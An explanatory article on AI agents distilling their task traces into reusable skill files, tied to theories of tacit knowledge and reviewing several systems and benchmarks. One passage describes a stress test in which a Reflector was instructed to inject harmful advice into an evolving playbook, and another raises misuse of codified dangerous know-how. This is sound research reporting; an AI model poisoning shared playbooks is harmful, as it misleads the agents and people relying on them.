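# Playbooks written by AI agents and the codification of tacit expertise

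## What is an agent-written playbook, and what is tacit knowledge?

An agent-written playbook is a procedure that an AI system writes down after doing a task, so that other AI systems or people can do the same kind of task without working it out again. The practice is recent, but it bears on an older subject in philosophy and sociology called tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. Some skill that used to come only with practice now exists as text that anyone can copy.

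### Agents, traces and skill files

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. To fix a broken program, for instance, an agent runs it, reads the error message, edits the code and runs it again.

Each run leaves a trace, the full record of what the model read, wrote and did, and what came back. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes it as the end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the trace from the outcome. A flight-booking agent's trace may end with a message confirming the booking, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The difference matters to anyone learning from traces, because a run that ends with a report of success may have failed.

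A playbook, also called a runbook, is a reusable written procedure for a kind of task. A skill file is a playbook packaged so that an agent can find and load it. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published standard for the format, requires only a folder with a text file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The instructions follow in any layout, and the folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. At startup an agent reads only the names and descriptions, about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill file. It loads the whole SKILL.md when a task seems to match, and opens the other files only if the work requires them. An agent can therefore have hundreds of playbooks available without filling up the limited amount of text it can process at once.

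Nous Research's *Working with Skills*, the user guide to the open-source agent Hermes, gives a template with four headings: when to use the skill, the procedure, the pitfalls, and the verification. A spreadsheet skill shows what goes under them. In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with Anthropic's skill file for Excel workbooks, had an agent attempt 200 spreadsheet problems with it, and then had the same model revise the file based on the traces of those attempts.

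The file is for jobs that read or change an Excel workbook. The agent added steps to list the sheets and find the headers before touching anything, copy the input workbook, read and transform the data with one programming library and write it back with another, and run a recalculation script after writing any formula. The pitfalls are less obvious. Formulas written by the second library remain text until that script has run. If the first library does the writing, it silently replaces formulas with fixed values. Deleting a row renumbers every row beneath it, so deletions should go from the bottom up. The final check is to reopen the saved file and confirm that every target cell holds the expected value. Rarer quirks, such as how to read a cell's colour, went into 13 separate reference files.

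A person who has automated Excel for a few years knows most of this, probably from mistakes that ruined a workbook. The agent also learned from its mistakes. Its most common error was forgetting to recalculate, and 55% of the 323 revisions that Ni and colleagues collected dealt with it. Agent Skills, in its advice to authors, calls such facts "gotchas" and rates them the most valuable content in many skill files. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) draws on hundreds of skill files used inside the company and reaches the same conclusion. Most of the best files began as a few lines and a single gotcha, and grew as staff added new cases.

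Agents sometimes write skill files unprompted. CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills* describes a test in which a blogger gave Hermes a broken script for training a prediction model and told it to debug the script, without mentioning skills. Hermes got the script running in 14 tool calls and then saved a skill file on cleaning data. This is one test on one small task, and much of the file is general advice (inspect the data, handle missing values) of the sort that Agent Skills warns authors against. The script also measured its accuracy on the same rows it had trained on, so its perfect score meant little, and an experienced analyst would have distrusted it. Hermes recorded how to get past the errors it met, but the shortened version of the file that CodeCut printed has no warning about the score.

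### How a playbook differs from a tool, a plan and a memory

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 65 papers on reusable skills for agents, define a skill by four components:

S = (C, π, T, R)

O stands for what the agent can observe, G for its possible goals, H for the history of the run so far, A for the actions open to it, and Σ for the library of all its skills.

- **C, the applicability condition**, takes an observation and a goal and returns 1 if the skill suits the situation and 0 if it does not (C: O × G → {0, 1}). For the spreadsheet skill, C is 1 when the job involves an Excel workbook.
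- **π, the policy**, takes the current observation and the history and returns what to do next (π: O × H → A ∪ Σ). That may be a single action, or a call to another skill, which is how large procedures grow out of small ones. The policy can be instructions in plain language, program code, a trained neural network or a mixture.
- **T, the termination condition**, returns 1 when the skill has finished, whether it succeeded or failed (T: O × H × G → {0, 1}).
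- **R, the interface**, consists of a name, the inputs the skill needs and what it gives back, so that an agent or another program can call it.

The argument for these four parts is that a skill fails if any one is missing. Without C, an agent cannot determine when the skill applies. Without T, whatever called the skill has no signal for when to resume. A skill without R cannot be used outside the system that learned it, and one without π is only a label. Three of the parts come from reinforcement learning, where Richard Sutton and colleagues had described an "option" as a set of starting situations, a policy and a stopping condition, and Jiang and colleagues added the interface, R.

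Real skill files fit the formula loosely. The SKILL.md format requires a name and a description, which roughly cover R and C, but it does not require a stopping rule. The model reads the description and judges whether the skill fits, so no program computes C. Plain-language playbooks are easy to write and audit, according to the survey, but they can be interpreted in different ways, and ordinary software tests cannot verify them.

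The formula is more useful for distinguishing playbooks from similar ideas. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search or a command that saves a file. It has no sequence of steps and no rule about when to use it, though a playbook may use many tools. A plan has steps, but an agent makes it for one job and then discards it. Stored memory lasts, but it holds facts and events instead of procedures. Nous Research gives users the rule of thumb that memory is what belongs on a sticky note and a skill is what belongs in a reference document. For example, a user's preference for dark mode is a memory, while instructions for deploying a program to a particular server are a skill.

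A raw trace is not a playbook either, even when the run went well. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents given cleaned-up traces of earlier runs with agents given skill files distilled from the same runs. The traces included failed attempts and irrelevant exploration, while the skill files covered only what to do, what to check and what to avoid. The paper also used a language model to classify what the skill files had contributed. The model attributed 65.7% of cases to a steadier procedure and 4.5% to a fact the agent had lacked. A model's labels are a rough measure, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that these files mostly carry know-how.

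### Tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowing in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summarized it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell." He gave the example of a person who can pick out a familiar face among a million but can't say how. *Personal Knowledge* gives an example more relevant to written procedures. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, and for a given lean, the tightness of the curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. This rule is correct, but hardly any cyclist knows it and nobody learns to ride by reading it.

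Polanyi concluded that all knowledge rests on a tacit base. Even a textbook depends on readers who can understand its words and apply them, and a second textbook teaching that ability would itself require some of it. On this view, a playbook is useful only to a reader who already has enough skill to apply it. A language model trained on a vast amount of text may be better able to use one than a human novice, at least for work on a computer.

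Know-how can be called tacit because nobody has put it into words or because nobody could. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by what keeps each from being put into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but have not, whether because they want to keep it secret, have never taken the trouble, or do not realise that others lack it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like a cyclist's balance. Scientists could in principle describe it in full, but a learner would still have to practise. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. The standard example is the unwritten rules of a language, which people acquire by living among its speakers. Collins saw no way of making these rules explicit.

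Collins had seen the problem among physicists. A team under Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had spent 20 years measuring how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses its energy. For a long time, Western laboratories could not reproduce the results, and they began to doubt them. They trusted the results again only when Russian and Western scientists made the measurements together.

The spreadsheet gotchas are relational tacit knowledge. Someone could have written them down at any time, and an agent eventually did. Computer work requires little physical skill, so it should be possible to write down a larger share of the expertise it involves than of the expertise in surgery or laboratory work.

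### Codification

Codification means turning know-how into text or code that someone else can use. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi called this "externalization" in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995). It was one of four conversions in their model, along with learning by shared practice, combining existing documents, and absorbing written knowledge through use. In one of their cases, engineers at Matsushita, now Panasonic, were struggling in 1985 to mechanise kneading for a bread machine. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, became an apprentice to the head baker of a hotel in Osaka and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The team then needed a year of experiments to build that motion into a prototype.

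A follower of Polanyi would object that the engineers never converted the baker's skill, because they found one movement that mattered and built a machine around it, while the rest of what he knew stayed with him. The objection seems right, but the machine still made bread. A written procedure can likewise leave out most of an expert's skill and be enough for a particular job.

Agents make this step easier. Tanaka had to imitate the baker for a time before there was anything to write down, whereas an agent's trace already contains every command and error message, so extracting a playbook means sorting and condensing that record. Part of the agent's skill still can't be extracted this way. The trace shows which step the model took, but what made that step likely lies in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, which nobody can read as instructions.

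Max Boisot, another management scholar, argued that the more codified and abstract knowledge is, the more easily it spreads without the person who holds it. Codified knowledge tends to become public, so an owner who wants to keep control of it has to put up barriers, such as patents or official secrecy. Skill files fit this pattern. ClawHub, a public site where people publish and download skill files, had more than 10,700 of them within weeks of its launch, according to the survey by Jiang, Li and colleagues.

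However, people may have written instructions for a process and still be unable to carry it out. Henry Bessemer sold the patent rights to his steelmaking process in the nineteenth century, and the buyers sued him because they could not get it to work. Bessemer could make it work, and he set up his own steel company.

### Why this matters for misuse

Some serious harms have been rare partly because few people have the skills they require. Motive, materials and the law also hold people back, but historians of weapons programmes have argued that hands-on know-how was a separate obstacle. If agents can write down what people could once learn only through practice, that obstacle may shrink. Collins's distinctions suggest that it would shrink first where the missing knowledge could be written down but hasn't been.

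Playbooks written by agents raise three questions. The first is how much dangerous know-how a playbook can carry, and whether it helps a reader who lacks the skill behind it. Developers often judge how dangerous a model is by comparing it with human specialists, so the second is whether that comparison still measures the danger once some of the specialists' skill can circulate as a file. The third is which records model providers should keep and what they should refuse to pass on, since traces of this work often pass through their systems.

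## How do agents turn their own runs into written procedures?

Systems that write playbooks mostly follow the same cycle. An agent runs a task, and a person, a program or a model judges whether it succeeded. The system compares traces of successful and failed runs, extracts a lesson, sometimes tests it, and stores it. The agent retrieves the lesson when a similar task comes up, and the system may revise or delete it based on later results. Few designs include every step. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* that mistakes carry over from one step to the next. For instance, an incomplete skill is harder to find, and a poor search can bring up an unsuitable one.

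### Early systems

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, plays the video game Minecraft and stores its skills as program code. According to the survey by Jiang and colleagues, it attempts increasingly complex tasks and checks its own results, and when it succeeds at something new, the solution becomes a candidate for its library.

ExpeL, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published soon afterwards, writes advice in plain language instead of code. It compares failed and successful attempts at a set of practice tasks and draws general insights from them. Agent Workflow Memory, published by Zora Wang and colleagues in 2024, condenses an agent's past web-browsing runs into routines, such as the usual steps for finding an order in a shop's records, and gives the agent the relevant ones.

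Agent Workflow Memory learns only from successful runs. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) also gave it failed runs, and its success rate on a simulated shopping site fell from 44.4% to 42.2%, presumably because a routine copied from a failed run repeats the mistake. Their own design, ReasoningBank, stores strategies instead of routines and draws warnings from failures. It did better with the failed runs than without them. They left Agent Workflow Memory out of their programming tests because an agent that can type any command seldom repeats a fixed routine.

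### Running the task and judging the result

Suppose an agent has to merge the London and New York offices' sales workbooks for the first half of 2026 and sort the result by date. Both workbooks store dates as text, but the London office writes the day first and the New York office writes the month first, so 03/04/2026 means 3 April in the London file and 4 March in the New York file.

On its first attempt, the agent uses a programming library to convert the dates. The library picks a format for each cell separately and tries month first. London's 25/04/2026 comes out right, because there is no 25th month, but 03/04/2026 becomes 4 March, with no error message. On the second attempt, the agent copies and sorts the dates as text, which puts London's 3 April (03/04) ahead of its 12 January (12/01).

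The third attempt works. The agent searches each file for a date with a number above 12, which shows whether the day comes first or second. It then converts each file's dates using that file's format, writes them as real date values, and compares the merged workbook with the originals.

Before a system can learn from these attempts, something has to determine that only the last one succeeded. The most reliable way is to check the results against an answer key. The spreadsheet problems that Ni and colleagues used came with correct results, but most office work does not. ReasoningBank therefore has the model that did the task judge whether it succeeded, based on its own trace and the final state of the web page. On the shopping tasks, this judge was right 72.7% of the time. Such a judge could easily pass the agent's first attempt, which ran without errors and produced a complete workbook.

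Even checking against an answer key can't reveal that a success was lucky. If every sale had fallen after the 12th of the month, the library would have converted every date correctly, and the system might have recorded "let the library convert the dates" as a rule. The next workbook with a sale on 3 April would then have a wrong date. *EvolvingBrain* (2026), a design for agents that act in open-ended environments, allows for this by searching successful traces for problems too.

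It is not clear how much misjudged runs matter in practice. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy and found similar success rates when the judge was between 70% and 90% accurate, although a perfect judge was best. One reason may be that they instruct the agent to consider at each step whether a stored lesson applies, so it can ignore a bad one. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, however, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a playbook could lower accuracy. Their system updated its playbook while labelling figures in financial documents, and without the correct answers its accuracy fell to 67.3%, from 70.7% with no playbook. The model had no feedback such as an error message or a failed program to learn from, and misleading lessons accumulated.

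### Comparing traces and extracting a lesson

ReasoningBank gives the model different instructions for successful and failed traces. The model explains why a successful approach worked, or reflects on what caused a failure and states how to prevent similar failures. A trace yields at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the content. The model is instructed to write lessons that do not depend on a particular website.

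A single trace gives the model little to compare, so Ouyang and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent attempts each task several times. The model then looks for what the successful attempts had in common and the failed ones lacked. In the spreadsheet example, all three attempts read the files and wrote a workbook, but only the last one determined each file's format before converting anything.

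The model may still pick the wrong cause. Ni and colleagues compared two diagnoses for each of 33 failures. One came from a single call to a model that read only the log of the run, and the other from an agent that could open the workbooks, compare them with the correct answer and try out a fix. The two diagnoses strongly agreed in only four cases and clearly disagreed in 18. When the log contained an error about reading the data, the log-only model named it as the main cause 57% of the time, against 14% for the agent. In one case the log-only model gave three reasons for a failure although the output was already correct. Error messages are easy to notice in a log, but the mistake that ruined the workbook may not have produced one, as in the agent's first attempt at the dates.

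A correct diagnosis can also lead to a lesson that is too general or too specific to be much use. "Check dates carefully" doesn't explain how to check them, and "The London file puts the day first" doesn't help with files from other offices. Zhang and colleagues describe a drift towards overly general lessons, which they call brevity bias. They cite earlier work on writing software tests, in which repeated attempts to improve the instructions kept producing near-identical lines such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected."

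A useful entry from the three spreadsheet attempts would fall somewhere in between:

For example, an agent can write a playbook for merging Excel files from different sources that use different date formats. In each file, the agent first finds a date with a number above 12 in the day or month position. That number is the day, so it shows which order the file uses. The agent then converts each file separately and states its format, because a library that picks a format cell by cell can swap day and month without an error message. It writes the results as real date values before sorting them, because dates stored as text sort by their first digits, which puts 3 April before 12 January in a day-first file. Finally, the agent reopens the merged file, confirms the number of rows, and compares several dates from before the 13th of the month with the originals.

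The procedure and the check came from the successful attempt, and the pitfalls from the failed ones. A system that kept only successes would have recorded the right method without the reasons for it, and a later agent might have skipped the first step to save time.

### Testing the lesson

ReasoningBank saves new lessons without testing them. Ni and colleagues require the agent that analyses a failure to make a small correction to the output and check that it now matches the right answer. If the agent can't explain a failure, the system discards that failure. The check confirms the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the written rule will help anyone. EvolvingBrain goes further by having the agent retry the same task from the start with the new lesson. If the problem persists, the system revises the lesson and the agent tries again, up to a limit.

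A lesson that helps an agent pass a task on a second try can still cause errors on other tasks. A rule about converting dates, for example, could lead an agent to convert product codes that look like dates, such as 03-04. Ni and colleagues saw such side effects when they added revisions to a skill file one at a time, each time choosing the one that helped most on a small set of trial problems. At one step, 57 problems went from wrong to right and 21 from right to wrong; at another, 26 improved and 46 got worse. Most of the new errors were unrelated to the failure that the revision was meant to fix.

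The value of a revision therefore depends on what else is in the file. Ni and colleagues also searched for good combinations of revisions. This improved most scores, but the agent had to redo the trial problems for each combination. Fifteen possible revisions give 32,768 combinations, so the agent can try only a small sample of them.

### Storing lessons without losing them

The simplest way to store a lesson is to add it to the end of a list, as ReasoningBank does. Another is to keep one document and have a model rewrite it after each task, but the model tends to shorten the document. Zhang and colleagues observed this in a playbook for an agent that operates everyday apps such as email and music players. After 60 updates, the playbook had 18,282 tokens and the agent completed 66.7% of its tasks. The next rewrite cut the playbook to 122 tokens, and the agent's score fell to 57.1%, below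 the 63.7% it had scored before it had a playbook. They call this context collapse, where "context" means the text that a model receives along with its task.

Their own system, Agentic Context Engineering, produces what they call "evolving playbooks" and avoids full rewrites. It divides the work among three roles, all of which the same model can fill:

- **The Generator** attempts the task and notes which playbook entries were useful or misleading.
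- **The Reflector** reads the trace and extracts lessons, going over it several times if necessary.
- **The Curator** turns the lessons into short new entries for the playbook.

An ordinary program, not a model, then adds the new entries to the playbook and leaves the rest of the text alone. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, one for how often the Generator found it helpful and one for how often it was harmful. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the entry-by-entry updates with full rewriting, most of the system's advantage disappeared.

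To avoid repetition in the playbook, the program merges entries that are close in meaning. It compares their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. This could mistakenly merge entries that differ only in one important detail, such as "the day comes first" and "the month comes first."

Bad entries can still get into a playbook. Zhang and colleagues tested their effect by instructing a Reflector to give harmful advice at set intervals. The playbook still helped when the Reflector did this at every fifth update, but when it did so at every update, the agent labelled financial figures less accurately than it did without a playbook.

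### Finding the right lesson later

A stored lesson helps only if the agent finds it when it is needed. ReasoningBank compares the embedding of the new task with those of earlier tasks and adds the lessons from the most similar one to the agent's instructions. On the shopping site, the agent succeeded on 39.0% of tasks without stored lessons and 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task, but only 44.4% with lessons from four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra lessons introduced conflicts and noise.

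Similar wording also doesn't reliably show that two tasks need the same rules. A request to merge two guest lists sounds like the sales job but may involve no dates, while a request to find overdue invoices sounds different but needs the same date rules. *Demystifying Agent Skills* reports that agents went wrong when they retrieved the wrong skill file, used one in the wrong context or followed it too rigidly. For example, an agent following the date entry too rigidly might search for a number above 12 in a file that spells out "3 April 2026."

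Researchers disagree about how long a playbook should be. Zhang and colleagues argue that people benefit from concise generalisations, whereas language models do better with long, detailed text and can pick out what matters. They accept that some tasks, such as a number puzzle with a fixed winning method, need only one rule. *SkillSmith* (2026), a system that writes skill files for small models running on a user's own computer, sets a maximum length because those models can process less text and are worse at attending to the relevant instructions in a long file. Both views could be right for the models they concern.

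### Revising and deleting

Suppose the next workbook covers only the first 12 days of a month. No day number in it is above 12, so the entry gives the agent no way to tell whether the day or the month comes first. The agent guesses wrong. The entry doesn't cover this case, so it needs a new line telling the agent to compare the file with another record or ask the person who sent it when the dates don't settle the order.

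However, a failure does not always mean that the playbook needs changing. The agent may have read the entry and ignored it. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) criticises methods that blame an instruction because the run failed, without checking whether the agent followed it. Such methods rewrite correct guidance, or repeat guidance that the agent will ignore again. The agent may also never have opened the file, so each SkillSmith failure report lists the skill files the agent loaded.

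When the playbook is at fault, the system still has to find the faulty passage. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) borrows a method from software debugging. It uses the traces to identify suspicious actions, links those actions to particular passages in the skill file, and then edits those passages. The comparison with software is good but imperfect, because an agent, unlike a program, may follow an instruction in one run and skip it in the next.

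Deletion gets less attention than the other steps. ReasoningBank never removes anything, because Ouyang and colleagues wanted to keep their experiment simple. In daily use, old rules would pile up. If both offices switched to real date values, the entry on mixed formats would add needless steps, and a playbook that described a discontinued program could do damage. Jiang and colleagues include retirement in the last stage of the lifecycle in their survey, and Agentic Context Engineering can remove old or little-used entries when the playbook reaches a set length. Because the entries are in plain language, a person can also delete one that turns out to be wrong or that the law requires the owner to remove.

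### Merging many traces into one skill directory

When a system updates its playbook after each run, the result depends on the order of the runs. Each update affects the next run, so an early mistake can shape everything after it. Trace2Skill, a three-stage method from Ni and colleagues, avoids this by collecting all the traces before changing the playbook.

An agent attempts each problem in a practice set once, starting with the same skill file every time. The file can be one that people wrote, like Anthropic's Excel skill, or a rough draft that a model wrote from general knowledge. The traces are then sorted into successes and failures using an answer key.

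**Proposing.** Up to 128 copies of the model work in parallel as analysts. Each reads one trace and the starting skill file, then proposes a patch, or set of edits, to that file. If the trace records a success, the analyst reads it once, looking for behaviour worth repeating. If it records a failure, the analyst investigates for longer, opening the files, finding the cause and verifying a fix. No analyst sees another's patch.

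**Merging.** The model combines the patches in groups of up to 32, then combines the results, until one patch remains. With N patches and groups of B, this takes L rounds:

L = ⌈log_B N⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. About 70 patches from failures need two rounds, because the first reduces them to three and the second to one. In each round, the model removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and keeps edits that do not overlap. A program then applies the final patch. It rejects edits to files that do not exist, holds back edits that touch the same lines and checks the format of the finished skill file.

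At the merging stage, the model is instructed to favour edits that many analysts proposed after reading different traces, and to state them as general principles. When many analysts propose the same edit, that is evidence that the problem is common to the kind of work rather than specific to one workbook. For example, one analyst read a trace in which the agent had been told to delete rows within a certain range and had also deleted rows outside it. The analyst proposed a patch about staying within the range. Another 52 patches dealt with related damage to workbook structure, and the merged skill file has a general procedure for deleting rows safely.

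About 15 of the 323 patches (4.6%) included advice to write dates and numbers as proper values instead of text, because both libraries the agent used can turn dates into text without warning. The agent in the invented example made this mistake on its second attempt. A system could not have determined from that one trace whether the problem was common or peculiar to the two offices.

Counting how often a mistake occurs can give too little weight to rare but serious ones. An error that destroys a workbook might appear in only one trace, and in the spreadsheet run the rare cases went into the reference files, which an agent may never open. Trace2Skill also needs a batch of problems with known answers, which a company would have to prepare for its own work, but it produces an ordinary skill directory that any agent can load without searching through old lessons. With the parallel design, merging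 the lessons from failures took about three minutes, compared with an hour for a version that edited the file after each trace.

### Training an agent to manage its own skills

In most of these designs, the developers' program decides when to write or change a lesson. *SkillMaster* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent to make that decision. After each task, the agent reviews its trace, the skills it used and the outcome, and must then either propose a new skill, update an existing one or leave the collection as it is.

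The training method is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results so that it becomes more likely to repeat what led to them. A reward for finishing the task would not show whether an edit to a skill was any good. Yang and colleagues therefore test each edit on four related tasks, which the agent attempts once with the old collection and once with the new. A failed attempt scores 0. A successful one scores

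1 + (M − steps) / M

where M is the maximum number of steps, so quicker successes score higher. The usefulness of the edit is then

U = d + 0.3 × (w − l) / 4

where d is the average change in score, w is the number of tasks that improved and l the number that got worse. The second term makes it harder for one unusual result to decide the matter.

In the date example, the agent has a limit of 20 steps per task. With the old collection, it fails two of the four related merging tasks, finishes one in 15 steps and one in 10, for scores of 0, 0, 1.25 and 1.5. With the new date entry, it finishes three tasks in 10 steps each and still fails the fourth, for scores of 1.5, 0, 1.5 and 1.5. The average change is 0.44. Two tasks improved and none got worse, which adds 0.15, so U is about 0.59. During training, the system keeps an edit only if U is above zero.

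The same model learns both to do tasks and to edit skills, and the rewards for the two are on different scales. Training therefore compares task results only with other task results and edits only with other edits. Otherwise, a large reward for one could distort what the model learns about the other.

After training, edits are no longer tested on related tasks, and the agent saves every valid one whether or not it helps. The quality of the skill collection then depends on the judgement the agent acquired in training on simulated household chores, online shopping and questions that require a search. The agent also built on the work of other systems. Claude wrote the worked examples for the first phase of training, and an earlier system supplied the initial skills.

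### Moving skills from text into weights

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) object to loading skill files in *SKILL0*. They argue that searches return irrelevant guidance, that the text takes up context space at every step, and that a model following written instructions has not learned the skill it is carrying out. Their method uses skill files as support during training and then removes them.

At the start, the agent practises with all the files available. Training proceeds in stages, and the number of files the agent may use falls steadily. With N files and K stages, the limit at stage s is

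N × (K − s) / (K − 1)

rounded up. Six files and three stages give limits of 6, 3 and 0. To choose which files stay, the system regularly tests the agent on matching tasks with and without each file. It drops any file that no longer improves the agent's results and keeps the most helpful of the rest, up to the limit. In the last stage, the agent works with no skill files, and whatever it still does well must come from its weights.

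In the spreadsheet example, the agent would practise merging workbooks with the date entry in view until it handled mixed date formats equally well without the entry. It would then check each file's date format without an instruction to do so.

Training a skill into a model's weights saves text at every step, but makes the skill harder to edit, share and inspect. A company can correct a line in a skill file in a minute or give the file to a different model, whereas changing a skill in the weights requires more training, and passing it on requires sharing the model. Reviewers also no longer have a skill file to inspect. They can read the original training files if they have them, but those files don't show which parts the model absorbed, and deleting them doesn't remove the skill.

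## Do these playbooks work, and do they help other agents?

Good human-written skill files raise agents' success rates on many specialised tasks, sometimes by a lot. Files that agents write for themselves after plenty of graded practice can match human-written ones, but those they write before attempting a task have had no effect or made results worse. The same file can help one model and hurt another.

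### Skill files that people wrote

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, natural science and cybersecurity. The agents attempted each task both without skill files and with files that people had written for that kind of work. By the contributors' estimates, most of the tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours, and 28 would take longer. An ordinary program, rather than a model, checked each result. The instructions never mentioned the skill files, so the agent had to find and open the relevant one itself. Reviewers rejected files that gave away the answer to a particular task.

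The test covered 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools. Each combination attempted every task three times in each condition, for a total of 9,396 runs. The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points, and every combination improved. According to the survey by Jiang and colleagues, the February 2026 version of the benchmark produced almost the same gain, 16.2 points over 7,308 runs.

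An agent that already passes most tasks has less room to improve, so Li and colleagues also report a normalised gain:

g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p₀ is the success rate without skill files and p₁ the rate with them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the Codex harness, went from 46.8% to 66.5%. Its normalised gain is 0.197 / 0.532, or 37%, so the files closed more than a third of the gap to a perfect score. The average for all 18 combinations was 25.5%.

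The gains were largest in natural science, where success rose from 42.0% to 70.8%, and smaller in software engineering (37.6% to 49.2%) and mathematics (45.7% to 55.4%). Li and colleagues suggest that models learn more about programming and mathematics in training and so need instructions less. One of the biggest improvements came on a task to find flood-risk stations in river-flow data. Without a skill file, agents improvised thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The skill file named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses as standard and gave the function calls for it, and the success rate rose to 68.5%. The method is public and was probably in the models' training data, so the file may have helped mainly by identifying it as the right one to use.

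These averages probably overstate how much a typical skill file helps. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, and they chose high-quality files, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their scale, compared with 6.2 for public skill files in general. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a design for a new benchmark, similarly objects that most tests give the right file for the task to an agent with no memory of earlier work, while in practice an agent chooses from whatever its user has installed.

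Results on software repositories are less encouraging. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) reports that a benchmark called *SWE-Skills-Bench* found no significant effect for 92 of 98 skill files. However, the benchmark made only ten paired comparisons per file, which is too few to distinguish a useless file from a moderately helpful one, so many of the 92 may help a little. The paper estimates that its own test would need about 56 fresh variants of a task to confirm the benefit of a typical helpful file from SkillsBench.

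### Files that agents wrote before trying the task

Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write their own skill files, with each model running as an agent in its developer's harness. Each model wrote the files in one session, then attempted the task in a fresh session with only those files. The models scored 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower, respectively, than they did with no files. Human-written files had raised the same models' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

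In the writing session, the model could read the task and look around its environment, but its instructions included the line "Do not solve the task directly." It therefore had no trace of an earlier attempt to learn from, and no errors or confirmed successes. It could write down only its existing knowledge and what it found in the environment.

Li and colleagues examined a small number of traces to find out what had gone wrong. In 10 of the 12 they audited from the GPT-5.5 and Gemini runs, the agent never opened the files. In one Claude run, where both sessions shared a workspace, writing the skill file took up the whole run. The agent had already produced a correct result but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told to write a skill file, not to solve the task.

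Another task was to calculate the mass of a scanned object. The agent-written file listed as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres, and it included a script to convert them. The fresh session ran the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The human-written file contained a warning against assuming millimetres. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the mistake was more forgivable than it looks. It still shows a danger of writing a skill file without practising the task, since a guess in the file looks the same as a tested fact.

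Unread files can explain why the score didn't rise, but not why it dropped, since an unread file should barely change the score. The audit is too small to show how much of the drop came from bad advice and how much from how the test was run.

### Files that agents wrote after graded practice

Ni and colleagues got much better results with Trace2Skill, which merges lessons from many graded attempts into one skill file. Two versions of the Qwen3.5 model, with 122 billion and 35 billion weights, each wrote skill files and used them. The scores below are averages over three runs on 200 spreadsheet problems that neither model had practised on.

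| Skill file | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 19.0% |
| Draft from general knowledge | 26.2% | 20.2% |
| Same draft, revised from the larger model's failed runs | 49.0% | 28.8% |
| Anthropic's Excel file | 48.3% | 9.7% |
| Anthropic's file, revised from all the larger model's runs | 69.8% | 30.8% |
| Anthropic's file, revised from all the smaller model's runs | 55.0% | 29.7% |

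The draft written from general knowledge made almost no difference, which fits the SkillsBench result. After the larger model revised that draft using its own failures, the file helped it as much as Anthropic's did. The models, problems and file format stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the practice.

The best available explanation of why agent-written files failed in SkillsBench and succeeded here is that practice can turn up facts a model would not have guessed, such as the formula pitfalls in the Excel file. A model gains little from a file that repeats what it would have done anyway. But the practice conditions were favorable, since every problem came with a correct answer.

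Ni and colleagues' most striking result needs more caution. They also tested the files on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, which they converted into spreadsheets. The larger model answered 23.7% correctly with the draft from general knowledge and 81.4% with the version that the smaller model revised using its own failed runs. This 57.65-point rise is the largest of the 120 score changes they report for their main spreadsheet and table tests.

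Anthropic's unrevised file had already brought the larger model to 74.7% on the same questions. The model could evidently answer most of them, and something fairly simple, perhaps the way it read or saved the files, was probably lowering its score. The smaller model's file was also little help on the work it came from. It raised the larger model's score by one point on the 200 spreadsheet problems, and on a broader set it lowered the share of sub-problems solved by 7.7 points. The 57.65-point gain shows that a weaker model can write something very useful to a stronger one, but it is little evidence of how large the benefit usually is.

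The method also worked outside spreadsheets. On questions about scanned documents, the larger model improved from 70.3% to 92.5% with a file from its own practice. On competition mathematics, where it already scored about 90%, no file added more than four points.

### Is experience enough?

If experience is what matters, agents should improve when they write skill files after their own runs. Results from two benchmarks only partly support this explanation.

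*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields, arranged from easy to hard so that later tasks drew on skills from earlier ones. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise skill files. The paper compared these agents with agents that started every task afresh. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.3-Codex gained an average of 0.098, GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, gained 0.077, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 0.058. Scores rose in 14 of the 15 model-field pairings, counting only tasks with a valid answer in both conditions.

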